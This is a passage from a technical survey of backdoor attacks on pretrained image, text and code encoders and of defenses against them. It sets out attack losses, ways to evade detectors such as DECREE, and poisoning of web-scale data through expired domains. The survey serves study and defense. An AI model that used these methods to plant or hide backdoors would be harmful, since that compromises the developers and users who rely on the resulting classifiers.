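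*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses the class names as well as the labeled images. CLIP can turn a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into a vector and compare it with an image's vector, and an attacker who poisons the labeled images cannot change that phrase. With five classes and ten images per class from CIFAR-100, the method's clean accuracy was 98 percent, compared with 88 for FCert and 80 for nearest neighbors. With three poisoned images on a subset of ImageNet, its certified accuracy was 92 percent, compared with 70 for FCert. The standard test used only ten rounds of five test images, so 98 and 88 percent correspond to 49 and 44 correct predictions out of 50.

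These gains should be compared with the simplest use of CLIP, which classifies images by the class names alone. This classifier uses no labeled images, so poisoning the labeled data cannot change its predictions, and its certified accuracy equals its clean accuracy however many examples an attacker controls. It may be less accurate when the names describe the classes poorly, and it depends entirely on CLIP being clean.

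## Experiments with backdoored encoders

A classifier can inherit a backdoor from its encoder even when every labeled example is clean. The standard demonstration is *BadEncoder*, by Jinyuan Jia, Yupei Liu and Neil Gong, in which the attacker alters a clean encoder's parameters without tampering with the developer's labeled data or the training of the head. *FIDA* (2026), a paper on attacks against face encoders, calls this approach model injection to distinguish it from planting poisoned images in the pretraining data.

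### How BadEncoder builds the backdoor

The attacker starts with a clean encoder $g$, a collection $D$ of unlabeled images and a reference image $r$ of the target class. If the target is "truck", one photograph of a truck from the web can be enough. The attacker copies the clean encoder and trains the copy, $g'$, to minimize $L_0+\lambda_1L_1+\lambda_2L_2$. With one trigger and one reference image, the three terms are

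$$L_0=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}s\big(g'(T(x)),\,g'(r)\big),$$

$$L_1=-s\big(g'(r),\,g(r)\big),\qquad L_2=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}s\big(g'(x),\,g(x)\big),$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity and $T(x)$ is the image $x$ with the trigger added. $L_0$ falls as triggered images move toward the reference image in feature space. $L_1$ keeps the reference image where the clean encoder put it, and $L_2$ does the same for ordinary images.

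Jia, Liu and Gong removed each term of the attack's loss in turn. They pretrained the encoder on CIFAR-10 and trained the heads on STL-10, where a head trained on the clean encoder reached 76.1 percent accuracy.

| Term left out | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 99.7 |
| $L_0$ (triggered images to reference) | 76.5 | 9.5 |
| $L_1$ (reference stays in place) | 75.9 | 59.2 |
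| $L_2$ (ordinary images stay in place) | 50.1 | 9.1 |

These figures count every triggered test image, so chance is about 10 percent. Without $L_1$, training can move the reference toward the triggered images, and they may meet outside the region that a head labels "truck". Without $L_2$, the features of ordinary images get worse, and a head trained on them misclassifies the reference image itself.

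### Why the head inherits the backdoor

In the poisoned-data attacks described earlier, the trigger shifts an image's vector in some direction, and the head learns from the poisoned examples to associate that direction with the target class. BadEncoder's trigger replaces the image's own features with those of the reference image. If the match were exact, then

$$f_\phi(g'(T(x)))=f_\phi(g'(r))$$

would hold for every image and every head. The size of the head, its training labels and its regularization would make no difference, because the head would receive the same input in both cases. Any head that correctly labels the reference image "truck" would also label every triggered image "truck".

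A linear head can inherit the backdoor without an exact match. Let $m_c$ be the target class's lead over class $c$ on the reference image, and let $e$ be the difference between the triggered image's vector and the reference's. The target's lead on the triggered image is $m_c+(w_t-w_c)\cdot e$, which is certain to stay positive if

$$\|e\|<\frac{m_c}{\|w_t-w_c\|}.$$

The right-hand side is the distance from the reference's vector to the boundary between the two classes. The attack can therefore tolerate more error when the head separates the classes widely.

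An experiment with three photographs of trucks supports this explanation. The head classified one correctly, and the attack built on it succeeded 99.73 percent of the time. The head misclassified the other two, and attacks built on them succeeded only 11.64 and 0.23 percent of the time. Because 0.23 percent is far below chance, the head probably gave most triggered images the same wrong label it gave that photograph. An attack using all three photographs succeeded 99.24 percent of the time, so collecting a few references protects the attacker against choosing a bad one.

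Changing the head's size or training settings hardly affected the attack. Jia, Liu and Gong tried a quarter as many hidden units, 100 training epochs instead of 500, and a learning rate ten times higher. Attack success stayed between 94 and 100 percent.

### Results on private and public encoders

The main experiments used ResNet-18 encoders that Jia, Liu and Gong had pretrained with SimCLR. The trigger was a white square covering about a tenth of a small image. They also backdoored two public encoders, one that Google had pretrained on ImageNet and the image encoder of OpenAI's CLIP. For heads trained on these two encoders, the square covered 5 percent of the image. Each cell in the table gives the percentage for the clean encoder, then for the backdoored one.

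| Encoder | Later task | Clean accuracy | Triggered images labeled as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR on CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | 81.8 / 82.3 | 2.8 / 98.6 |
| | STL-10 | 76.1 / 76.2 | 10.4 / 99.7 |
| | House numbers | 58.5 / 69.3 | 37.5 / 99.1 |
| Google, ImageNet | Traffic signs | 76.5 / 78.4 | 5.5 / 98.9 |
| | STL-10 | 95.7 / 95.7 | 10.2 / 100.0 |
| | House numbers | 72.6 / 73.8 | 32.3 / 99.9 |
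| CLIP, trained head | Traffic signs | 82.4 / 82.1 | 5.4 / 99.3 |
| | STL-10 | 97.1 / 96.7 | 10.0 / 99.8 |
| | House numbers | 70.6 / 70.3 | 20.8 / 100.0 |
| CLIP, class names only | Traffic signs | 29.8 / 29.8 | 2.0 / 99.8 |
| | STL-10 | 94.6 / 92.8 | 10.1 / 100.0 |
| | House numbers | 11.7 / 11.2 | 53.6 / 100.0 |

The last column gives the clean-encoder figures, a control that the DBD ablation lacked. Without a backdoor, the rate is close to chance on traffic signs and STL-10. It is higher on house numbers, partly because the target for the trained heads was "1", the most common digit.

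The trained heads had two hidden layers, so they were not linear probes. But using CLIP to classify images by matching them to class names amounts to using a linear head whose weights are the text embeddings of those names. The attack succeeded against this classifier at least 99.8 percent of the time.

A developer who compared encoders by clean accuracy would notice nothing wrong and might even prefer the backdoored one. On a dataset of house numbers, the backdoored CIFAR-10 encoder was almost 11 percentage points more accurate than the clean one. Jia, Liu and Gong suspect that the extra training happened to improve the features for this noisy dataset.

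The attacker does not need the provider's pretraining data. To backdoor CLIP, Jia, Liu and Gong used the CIFAR-10 training images. In another test they altered the CIFAR-10 encoder using only 10,000 photographs of food, and the attack succeeded 93 percent of the time on traffic signs, 98 percent on STL-10 and 85 percent on house numbers. Trigger size mattered more. With the same encoder, a high success rate required a square trigger at least about ten pixels wide on traffic signs, five on STL-10 and three on house numbers.

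### DRUPE hides the triggered images

BadEncoder maps all triggered images to nearly the same vector. *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.99 between the vectors of two triggered images, compared with 0.27 for clean images. The triggered images' vectors also lay far outside the region occupied by the clean ones, and a defender can look for both signs.

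Their attack, DRUPE, removes these signs by adding two goals to the training. The first is to reduce the distance between the two clouds of vectors, which they measure by projecting both onto random directions and comparing the distributions. Training could shrink this distance by squeezing all the clean vectors together, so they divide it by the spread of the clean cloud.

The second goal is to scatter the triggered images over the region of the target class. The attacker makes 50 copies of each reference image by cropping and recoloring it, and pulls each triggered image toward the nearest copy. A penalty on the similarity between triggered images keeps them apart.

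Averaged over nine combinations of encoder and task, the results were:

| | BadEncoder | DRUPE |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 81.3 | 80.5 |
| Attack success (%) | 99.0 | 97.7 |
| Similarity between triggered images | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| Similarity between clean images | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Distance between the clouds, relative to clean spread | 12.3 | 0.8 |

The attacker thus gives up little attack success to make the backdoor much harder to see in the features. DRUPE shows that a downstream classifier can inherit the backdoor even if the triggered images do not share one point in feature space, as long as they fall in the region that the classifier's head assigns to the target class. DRUPE also seems to depend less than BadEncoder on a good reference. When all three references were outliers of their class, it still succeeded nearly 70 percent of the time.

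Scattering the images makes the attack less successful on some classifiers. With CLIP's class names, DRUPE succeeded 91.4 percent of the time and BadEncoder 99.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues tested both teams' released encoders and found 97.6 to 99.6 percent success for BadEncoder, but 80.5 to 98.1 percent for DRUPE. The lowest figure was for CIFAR-10, where Tao and colleagues had measured 98.4 percent. Zhang and colleagues' heads were also less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, at 71 percent instead of 84. A less accurate head assigns more of the target class's region to other classes, which would weaken an attack that spreads its images over the whole region.

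### Poisoning the pretraining data

An attacker who cannot alter the encoder's parameters can poison its pretraining data instead. CorruptEncoder (2024), like CTRL and the patch attack by Saha and colleagues, does this by making the trigger appear together with the target class.

An attacker needs to poison only a small share of the data. CTRL poisoned 1 percent of the images. For encoders trained on captioned images, *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* reported high attack success with only 0.01 percent, according to Tao and colleagues. In a collection as large as CLIP's 400 million captioned images, that would still be 40,000 images. Saha and colleagues note that inspecting such large collections by hand is prohibitively expensive.

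These attacks were weaker than direct changes to the parameters when Zhang and colleagues trained heads on clean labels. CorruptEncoder succeeded 58.5 percent of the time and Saha and colleagues' attack 36.5 percent, both on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. CTRL succeeded 44.9 percent of the time on CIFAR-10, about half the rate in its original paper, and no more often than chance on STL-10. The attacker has less control over the result because the provider chooses the training method and the clean images weaken the effect of the poisoned ones.

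Newer attacks are narrowing this gap. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) reports raising attack success on a 100-class subset of ImageNet by 1.2 to 45.9 percent over earlier attacks of this type. The method also extends to encoders trained on captions.

### Does freezing make matters worse?

Freezing an encoder preserves a backdoor in it, whereas full fine-tuning may accidentally damage the backdoor. Tao and colleagues compared the two methods on clean labeled images from STL-10, using an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 and backdoored with DRUPE.

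| What the developer trained | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | 74.4 | 96.7 |
| Whole network | 76.2 | 48.6 |

Freezing the encoder made matters worse in this test. Full fine-tuning halved the attack success rate and slightly improved accuracy, but the classifier was still unsafe because the trigger worked almost five times as often as chance would predict.

Fine-tuning helped much less in another test. Tao and colleagues applied it as a defense to a DRUPE encoder used to classify traffic signs, and attack success fell only from 97.2 to 81.2 percent. Clean accuracy also fell, from 80.4 to 75.4 percent, so the fine-tuning was strong enough to harm the classifier but left most of the backdoor intact.

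Backdoors in encoders for computer code can also survive fine-tuning on clean data. *Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models!* (2026) describes an attack on models such as CodeBERT, which turn source code into feature vectors. The attacker releases a poisoned encoder, and users fine-tune it on their own clean datasets. Across three encoders and three software engineering tasks, the attack succeeded 91.62 percent of the time on average, and performance on ordinary inputs fell by 1.26 percent. Users of CodeBERT usually fine-tune the whole encoder. If that was also done in these experiments, updating every layer on clean data gave almost no protection.

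The linear model from Kumar and colleagues helps to explain why clean data can leave a backdoor intact. Write the trigger as a pattern $q$ added to the image. One fine-tuning step of size $\eta$ on a clean image $x$ changes the encoder's response to the trigger, $Bq$, by

$$-2\eta\,(v^\top Bx-y)\,(x\cdot q)\,v.$$

The change is small if the classifier already predicts the clean label well, because the error $v^\top Bx-y$ is then small. BadEncoder's $L_2$ term makes this more likely by keeping the features of ordinary images useful. The change is also small if the clean image contains little that resembles the trigger, because $x\cdot q$ is then close to zero. The attacker can make this more likely by choosing a pattern that rarely occurs in ordinary images.

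In a deep network, ordinary and triggered images pass through the same weights, so fine-tuning can disrupt the backdoor even without any triggered images. This is more likely when fine-tuning changes the weights a lot, for example because it runs for a long time at a high learning rate or because the original features suit the task poorly. Tao and colleagues compare their successful STL-10 run to training a new model from scratch. A short run at a low learning rate, on a task the encoder already handles well, should damage the backdoor much less. None of these experiments varies the learning rate or the number of clean images with everything else held fixed, so they do not show how much fine-tuning is enough to disrupt the backdoor.

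Whether a developer should freeze or fine-tune the encoder therefore depends on whether they distrust the encoder or the labels. If they trust the labels but not the encoder, full fine-tuning is somewhat safer than freezing, although it may leave most of the backdoor in place. If they trust the encoder but not the labels, freezing at least prevents the labels from changing the features. Neither method reliably protects a developer who distrusts both.

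### One trigger in the encoder and the labeled data

Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who supplies both a backdoored encoder and labeled data poisoned with the same trigger. The attacker poisoned 20 percent of the target class, and the developer trained only the head. The table gives attack success in percent, without any defense. The figures in the last column are approximate.

| Encoder attack | Later task | Encoder only | Encoder and labeled data |
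|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | Six combinations of encoder and task | 97.6–99.6 | 99–100 |
| DRUPE | Six combinations of encoder and task | 80.5–98.1 | 99 |
| CTRL | CIFAR-10 | 44.9 | 53 |
| CTRL | Traffic signs | 6.5 | 26 |
| Saha and colleagues | Ten ImageNet classes | 36.5 | 87 |
| CorruptEncoder | Ten ImageNet classes | 58.5 | 92 |

The labeled data may account for nearly all of the success in the last two rows, and the encoder's backdoor may have added nothing. The large increases therefore don't necessarily mean that the two backdoors reinforce each other. In the experiments with clean encoders, BadNets alone, which puts a visible patch in the labeled data, succeeded 92.9 percent of the time on the same ten ImageNet classes.

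DRUPE's result on CIFAR-10 is also close to what two separate attacks would achieve. The encoder alone gave 80.5 percent success, and BadNets with a clean encoder gave 92.2 percent. If each failed independently, at least one would succeed on

$$1-(1-0.805)(1-0.922)\approx 98.5\%$$

of triggered images. This is only a rough comparison, because BadNets and DRUPE use different patches. A direct test would put DRUPE's own trigger in the labeled data and train the head on a clean encoder.

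The shared trigger could still help the attacker in a way these averages don't show. BadEncoder fails when the head misclassifies the reference image, but it still maps triggered images to one point in feature space. A few poisoned examples with the target label could therefore train the head to assign that point to the target class. The attacker would then no longer need a well-chosen reference image, and might need to poison far less than 20 percent of a class.

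Two unrelated attackers can also backdoor the same classifier with different triggers. Zhang and colleagues combined an encoder backdoored with CorruptEncoder and labeled data poisoned with SIG. The encoder's trigger worked 54.2 percent of the time and the data's trigger 61.8 percent, about as often as each did alone. A developer who removed one backdoor would still have the other.

### What the attacker has to know

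An attacker using BadEncoder or DRUPE needs to know very little about the developer. The attacker has to guess that the later task will include the target class and that the head will correctly classify at least one of the reference images, but does not have to see the labeled data or know the design of the head.

Targeted attacks are limited because someone who wants a particular company's classifier to read stop signs as speed limit signs has to know that the company classifies traffic signs and get the company to use the altered encoder. But an attacker who publishes an encoder for general use can choose common tasks and wait for someone to build classifiers for them. One encoder can also carry several backdoors. Jia, Liu and Gong gave an encoder three triggers for three different tasks, and the attacks succeeded 93.4, 100 and 100 percent of the time.

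The backdoor may still do harm if the attacker guesses wrong. Suppose a developer uses an encoder with a "truck" backdoor to classify medical images. The task has no class for trucks, but if the backdoor still works on such images, adding the trigger to any of them moves its vector close to the truck's. The head would then tend to give all the triggered images the same diagnosis, whichever one it assigns to that point. The attacker could not choose the diagnosis in advance, but could still keep it from depending on what the image shows.

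Attacks through pretraining data usually require a closer match between that data and the later task. Zhang and colleagues note that CTRL works only when the later task's classes all appear in the pretraining data, and they tested CorruptEncoder and the attack by Saha and colleagues under the same condition. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* criticizes earlier attacks for this dependence and tries to remove it.

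The attacker also has to get the encoder to the developer. BadEncoder threatens only developers who obtain an encoder from an untrustworthy source. An attacker who poisons web images doesn't have to distribute an encoder, because a reputable provider may collect the images and unknowingly train and release a backdoored one.

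## Public encoders in practice: incidents, tests and repairs

At least one publicly released encoder appears to have learned a backdoor from ordinary web data, without any attacker. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* describes the case, though the paper is mainly about a method for finding poisoned images in the captioned data used to train CLIP and similar models. The researchers ran the method on CC3M, a public collection of about three million captioned web images that nobody was known to have poisoned.

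### The birthday cakes in CC3M

The method works because poison is usually rare. If an attacker poisons 0.01 percent of the data, a random batch of 2,048 images contains 0.2 poisoned images on average. A poisoned image in the batch therefore has mostly ordinary images as its nearest neighbors, and they are relatively far away, because a CLIP model trained on the data gives the trigger a region of its own. One version of the score for an image with feature vector $q$ is

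$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)},$$

where $N_k(q)$ contains the $k$ nearest neighbors of $q$ and $d_k$ is the distance from a vector to its $k$-th nearest neighbor. A score well above 1 means that the image has more empty space around it than its neighbors have.

The researchers trained a CLIP model on CC3M, ranked the images by a refinement of this score and checked the top-ranked ones by hand. Some were placeholders from websites that had removed the original picture. Others showed nearly the same birthday cake, always with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". The cake images appeared 798 times, in about 0.03 percent of the data. A batch of 2,048 images contains fewer than one of them on average, so they looked isolated despite being near-copies.

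That share is about three times the share needed for a deliberate attack on CLIP, so the researchers suspected that the cake had become a trigger. To test this, they searched for a mask and a pattern that would move any image's feature vector toward the vector of the cake caption, penalizing large masks and rough patterns. They then applied the mask and pattern to ImageNet test images and classified the images by matching them to captions. The attack succeeded 92.38 percent of the time on their own model. On a ResNet-50 model released by OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains CLIP models, a pattern found in the same way succeeded 98.92 percent of the time.

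These numbers are less conclusive than they look, because the search started from a picture of the cake that covered the whole image, and even a model without a backdoor should match that picture to a caption about a cake. The researchers ran the same search twice for "great white shark", and the patterns succeeded only 45.37 and 13.09 percent of the time, but those searches started from random patterns. Starting from a photograph of a shark would be a fairer control. Measuring how the success rate falls as the cake shrinks would also help, since the backdoor would be practical only if a small cake sticker could override everything else in the picture.

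The count of 798 refers to CC3M, but the OpenCLIP model also learned from CC12M, a larger collection. The high success rate suggests that CC12M contains similar images but does not show how many.

An attacker could arrange something similar on purpose. Large image collections often circulate as lists of links, so whoever owns a web domain controls what people download from it. According to *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, earlier work showed that an attacker could poison 0.01 percent of a web-scale dataset by buying expired domains for $10. Dead links are common, and the paper's researchers could download only 2.3 million of CC3M's image-caption pairs.

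A provider can use the same score to clean the data before training. In tests with deliberate attacks, the researchers removed the 10 percent of images with the highest scores and trained a new model on the rest. A small patch that had worked every time stopped working, and most other triggers succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. An attack that used a photo filter as its trigger still succeeded 9.6 percent of the time, and one with three triggers for different targets succeeded 15 percent of the time. For the patch attack, the average accuracy of linear probes on seven datasets barely changed, from 57.9 to 57.7 percent. After training the first model, the researchers needed about 15 minutes on four graphics processors to score CC3M.

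### What a signature can prove

Developers who download an encoder rarely have its training data, so they cannot run this check, but they can check that the file is the one the provider released. The provider computes a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if even one parameter changes, and signs it with a private key. The developer recomputes the hash from the downloaded file and verifies the signature with the provider's public key.

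Signing stops an attacker who adds a backdoor to a clean encoder and passes the result off as the original. It does not protect against a dishonest provider who signs a backdoored file, or an honest provider who trained on bad data. For example, if OpenCLIP signed the model with the cake trigger, the signature would be valid.

Harmless changes, such as converting an encoder to another file format or storing its parameters with fewer digits, also change the file's hash, so the provider's signature no longer covers it. The developer then has to trust whoever made the change or make the same change to the signed original.

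A provider could also publish a signed record of how it trained the encoder, including the code and a hash of every image. The hashes would help detect images replaced through expired domains, because a replacement would not match the record. But the record would not identify which images were harmful, and it would have listed the cakes in CC3M like any other training images. Checking that the provider followed the record could require repeating the training, which few users can afford for an encoder the size of DINOv3. Most developers will therefore have to test the encoder itself.

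### Searching for a small trigger

Testing a finished classifier can miss a backdoor in its encoder. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, backdoored an encoder so that it would represent images containing a trigger much like a picture of the house number "1". They then trained three classifiers on it and applied Neural Cleanse, a scanner that searches for a class that an unusually small pattern can push inputs into. A score above 2 counts as suspicious. The classifier for house numbers, the only one with a class for the attacker's target, scored 2.18. The classifier for everyday photographs scored 1.23, and the one for traffic signs scored 1.49.

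DECREE, the detector that Feng and colleagues proposed, examines the encoder without needing any classes. It searches for the smallest pattern that gives all images nearly the same feature vector. Let $m$ be a mask with values between 0 and 1, and $q$ a pattern. The altered image is $T(x)=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot q$, where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and DECREE solves

$$\min_{m,q}\ \|m\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{average } \cos\big(g(T(x_i)),\,g(T(x_j))\big) > 0.99 .$$

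It then divides the size of the mask by the largest size an input can have and flags the encoder if the ratio is below 0.1.

The test relies on the fact that attacks such as BadEncoder make the encoder produce very similar vectors for all images with the trigger. In one backdoored encoder, adding the trigger raised the average similarity between image vectors from 0.24 to 0.99. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised it only from 0.22 to 0.29, so making all the vectors similar takes a much larger pattern.

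The developer needs the encoder's parameters to compute gradients. The developer also needs some unlabeled images, which need not come from the encoder's training data. The search takes 15 to 20 seconds for small encoders.

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders. It caught 330 of the 333 backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 2 of the 111 clean ones. The attacks were strong, since when the target was an image, the researchers kept only encoders whose backdoor worked at least 99 percent of the time. False alarms would matter more in a search of a public library. If one encoder in a thousand had a backdoor and the false alarm rate were 1.8 percent, as in this test, DECREE would flag about 18 clean encoders for every backdoored one. Both false alarms were for small encoders trained on CIFAR-10. DECREE flagged none of the 36 clean encoders pretrained on ImageNet or CLIP's data, but with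 so few encoders, the true false alarm rate for this group could still be as high as 8 percent.

An attacker who knows about DECREE can avoid it. In one test, Feng and colleagues added a term to the attack's loss that pushed triggered images apart. This raised the ratio to 0.14, just above the threshold, but attack success on everyday photographs fell from 99.9 to 69.9 percent. DRUPE, described in the previous section, shows that an attacker can scatter the triggered images with a much smaller loss of attack success. DECREE also looks for small masks, so it can miss triggers that spread over the whole image, such as CTRL's.

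### Comparing an image with its reconstruction

*DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) checks each image as it arrives instead of judging the encoder as a whole. It trains a decoder to rebuild an image from its feature vector and a few visible patches. If a stop sign with a trigger has the feature vector of a truck, the decoder tends to produce something truck-like or nonsensical. The difference between this output and the original image reveals the backdoor.

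The decoder is given visible patches because a feature vector omits much of an image's color, texture and background, so the vector alone would produce poor reconstructions even of clean images. The patches cover about 10 percent of the image during training but only 1 percent at test time, so the decoder has to rely on the feature vector and the patches are unlikely to show the trigger. The method flags an image if its reconstruction error is more than 1.5 times the average during training.

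The developer must be able to run the encoder but does not need its parameters. The decoder's training images need no labels and can include a little poison. They can also come from another dataset, though this can weaken the method, as the table shows. AUROC measures detection, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 no better than guessing. The last two columns give attack success in percent before and after Hou and colleagues removed flagged images from the head's training data and the test images.

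| Attack | AUROC, related images | AUROC, other dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.981 | 0.993 | 100 | 1.3 |
| CTRL | 0.912 | 0.911 | 95.4 | 4.8 |
| DRUPE | 0.997 | 0.976 | 100 | 2.1 |
| Patch attack on CLIP | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100 | 0.0 |
| BadCLIP | 0.925 | 0.798 | 98.3 | 30.5 |

DRUPE was among the easiest attacks for DeDe to detect, although DECREE missed it in the same experiments. DRUPE spreads triggered images over the region of the target class, which hides them from a test that looks for clusters, but each image still has the features of the wrong class. BadCLIP, an attack on CLIP, optimizes its trigger to be hard to remove. DeDe was much less successful against this attack, especially when the decoder had been trained on a different dataset.

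These experiments also show that a backdoored encoder and poisoned labels can work together. When 1 percent of the head's training data was poisoned, BadCLIP succeeded 98.3 percent of the time. With clean data, it succeeded only 11.7 percent of the time, close to chance for ten classes. The same amount of poison raised attack success on a clean encoder only from 10.2 to 18.8 percent. A developer could therefore test an encoder with clean labeled data, find nothing wrong, and still get a backdoored classifier from a slightly poisoned dataset.

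False alarms limit DeDe's usefulness in a running system. At the threshold Hou and colleagues report for CTRL, the detector caught 87.2 percent of triggered images but also flagged 12.8 percent of clean ones. A traffic-sign system that rejected one ordinary sign in eight would be unusable without a fallback. For DRUPE, the false alarm rate was 2.4 percent.

DeDe did worse in a later test by Chen and colleagues. On encoders evaluated with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it reduced attack success only by losing most of the clean accuracy. They were comparing DeDe with their own method, so they had little reason to tune it. But the weaker result is plausible, because three of the five attacks in the original tests used encoders for CIFAR-10's small images, and a detailed photograph is harder to rebuild from a single vector.

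### Scanning text encoders

Classifiers that use CLIP with class names also depend on its text encoder. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AMDET, a detector for backdoors in text encoders.

A text encoder splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a vector for each. When a sentence contains the trigger, a backdoored encoder computes the other tokens' vectors mostly from the trigger, so they become nearly alike. AMDET searches for an artificial token that has this effect on any sentence. It optimizes the token's vector directly, because trying every possible word or phrase would take too long.

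The optimization also favors tokens that change the sentence's meaning and tokens to which the suspect encoder responds differently from an anchor model. The anchor is an earlier version from the same family, such as OpenAI's original CLIP, and the developer has to assume that it is clean. Without the anchor, AMDET detected no backdoors, so the method is best suited to finding changes made after the original release.

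Wang and colleagues tested AMDET on 1,800 backdoored encoders and 1,800 that they had fine-tuned on clean data. On average, it caught 88.89 percent of the backdoored encoders, and 91.87 percent of the encoders it flagged were backdoored. For CLIP encoders with triggers aimed at a target text, however, the results imply that it flagged about 13 percent of the clean ones. For SigLIP, it produced no false alarms but missed about a fifth of the backdoors. A scan takes five or six minutes on one consumer graphics card and requires access to the encoder's parameters.

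Wang and colleagues found artificial tokens that made OpenAI's CLIP ignore the rest of the sentence, although nobody had deliberately planted a backdoor. They compare these tokens to universal adversarial perturbations, changes that fool a network on almost any input without any poisoning. AMDET tries to distinguish planted backdoors from these natural ones by the shape of the loss around the token. Planted backdoors tend to sit at the bottom of a smooth bowl, while the loss around natural ones is irregular.

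The natural weakness may be hard to exploit, because the artificial token may not correspond to any text a user can type. The cake trigger is different because it came from particular repeated images. But both cases show that a backdoor test can flag an encoder that nobody attacked. The developer then has to decide whether the weakness matters.

### Comparing independently trained encoders

Chen and colleagues' Platonic Defense checks an encoder against other public encoders. Encoders trained separately on large amounts of data tend to agree on which images resemble each other, even if their architectures and training methods differ. If the encoder being checked places a stop sign with a sticker among speed limit signs while two others place it among stop signs, the disagreement is a reason for suspicion. The name refers to the hypothesis that large encoders converge on a similar representation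 of the world.

The feature vectors of different encoders have different lengths and axes, so the developer cannot compare them directly. The defense instead trains a small network on unlabeled images to judge whether the vectors belong together. A matched example contains the vectors that all the encoders give to one image. In the simplest mismatched example, the suspect encoder's vector comes from a different image than the others. The network outputs an energy $E$, and training minimizes

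$$-\log \sigma(-E_{\text{matched}})-\sum_{m}\log\big(1-\sigma(-E_m)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the sum runs over mismatched examples. Matched vectors get a low energy, and a high energy at test time suggests a backdoor. The developer needs no labels, no triggered images and no access to the suspect encoder's parameters.

Chen and colleagues proved that an ideal version of this energy separates matched from mismatched examples by at least the amount of information that the encoders share. The proof assumes that mismatched vectors are paired at random. BadEncoder's triggered vectors nearly fit this assumption because they hardly depend on what the image shows. An attack that moved features only a little would fit it less well.

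A second network repairs suspicious vectors. During training, it receives a noisy copy of the suspect encoder's vector and the reference encoders' vectors for the same image, and learns to remove the noise. At test time, it moves the suspicious vector toward one that is consistent with the reference vectors.

The main tests used linear probes. Chen and colleagues planted seven different backdoors in a DINO encoder, a predecessor of DINOv3, and repaired it using DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 as references. On average, the repair cut attack success from 99.18 to 3.43 percent. The share of triggered images classified correctly rose from 0.60 to 66.49 percent, and clean accuracy rose slightly, to 77.47 percent. For two attacks on CLIP, attack success fell to zero, and the classifier correctly classified 54.80 percent of triggered images, compared with 64.03 percent of clean ones.

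They also tested what happens when some of the references are compromised too. For this test they used four references, adding AIMv2 (a generative image encoder) and VLM2Vec (which is based on a large vision-language model).

| Compromised references | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 0.0 |
| DINOv2 | 59.0 | 0.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 32.7 | 25.7 |
| DINOv2 and AIMv2 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
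| DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 | 4.3 | 70.3 |
| All four | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The defense depended heavily on SigLIP 2. Losing it alone let a quarter of the attacks through, while losing any other single reference did little harm. However, clean accuracy fell whenever attack success rose substantially, so a developer with a trusted test set would probably notice. A more careful attacker would try to avoid this drop by keeping the references useful on clean images.

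References that share training data with the suspect encoder may also share its weaknesses. The birthday cake worked on two models trained separately, one on CC3M and the other on CC12M. If the references had learned the same association, they might agree with the suspect encoder, and the energy would stay low.

A developer with two trusted encoders may have little reason to keep the suspect one. Training the head on SigLIP 2 or DINOv2 features would be simpler and would avoid the backdoor. It would also be faster, because the defense has to run all three encoders on each image and then run 20 steps of the repair network. The suspect encoder is worth keeping mainly if it captures something the references miss, as an encoder for medical images might. But the encoders would then agree less about clean images, and the repair could remove that extra information.

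### Repairing an encoder by distillation

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, tested it as a way to copy what a backdoored encoder knows about ordinary images and leave the backdoor behind. They assume that the developer has a small set of clean images. The version that worked best has three steps:

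1. Fine-tune the suspect encoder on the clean images to weaken the backdoor. The result is the teacher.
2. Train a fresh encoder with the same architecture on the clean images. This is the student, which starts without a backdoor but has weak features.
3. Freeze the teacher and train the student to match it on clean images, including where in each image its internal layers respond most strongly.

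The short training in the second step is a compromise between two choices of student. A copy of the suspect encoder would start with good features but also with the whole backdoor, while an untrained network would have no backdoor but might have too few clean images to learn good features from.

Distillation reduced attack success from 80.87 to 27.51 percent and accuracy by 6.35 percent across four datasets and two attacks, BadEncoder and the patch attack by Saha and colleagues. The remaining attack success is well above the 10 percent expected by chance with ten classes. The student never sees the trigger during training, so it presumably picks up part of the backdoor from how the teacher responds to ordinary details that resemble the trigger.

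Han and colleagues did not include DRUPE among the attacks they tested. Distillation is also less convenient than using a downloaded encoder directly, because the developer has to fine-tune one network and train another before training the head. A developer who can get a trusted encoder would do better to switch to it. Distillation makes more sense when no replacement exists and a partial repair is better than none.

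### Trusted Core

Distillation repairs only the encoder and needs images the developer already knows are clean. Trusted Core, a defense by Zhang and colleagues, is meant for a developer who may have both a backdoored encoder and poisoned labeled data.

The procedure first selects a few training examples that are very likely to be clean. It then uses them to filter the encoder's channels, the separate feature maps inside the network, so that later training relies on channels that clean images support. Finally, it trains the classifier on this trusted set while gradually expanding it.

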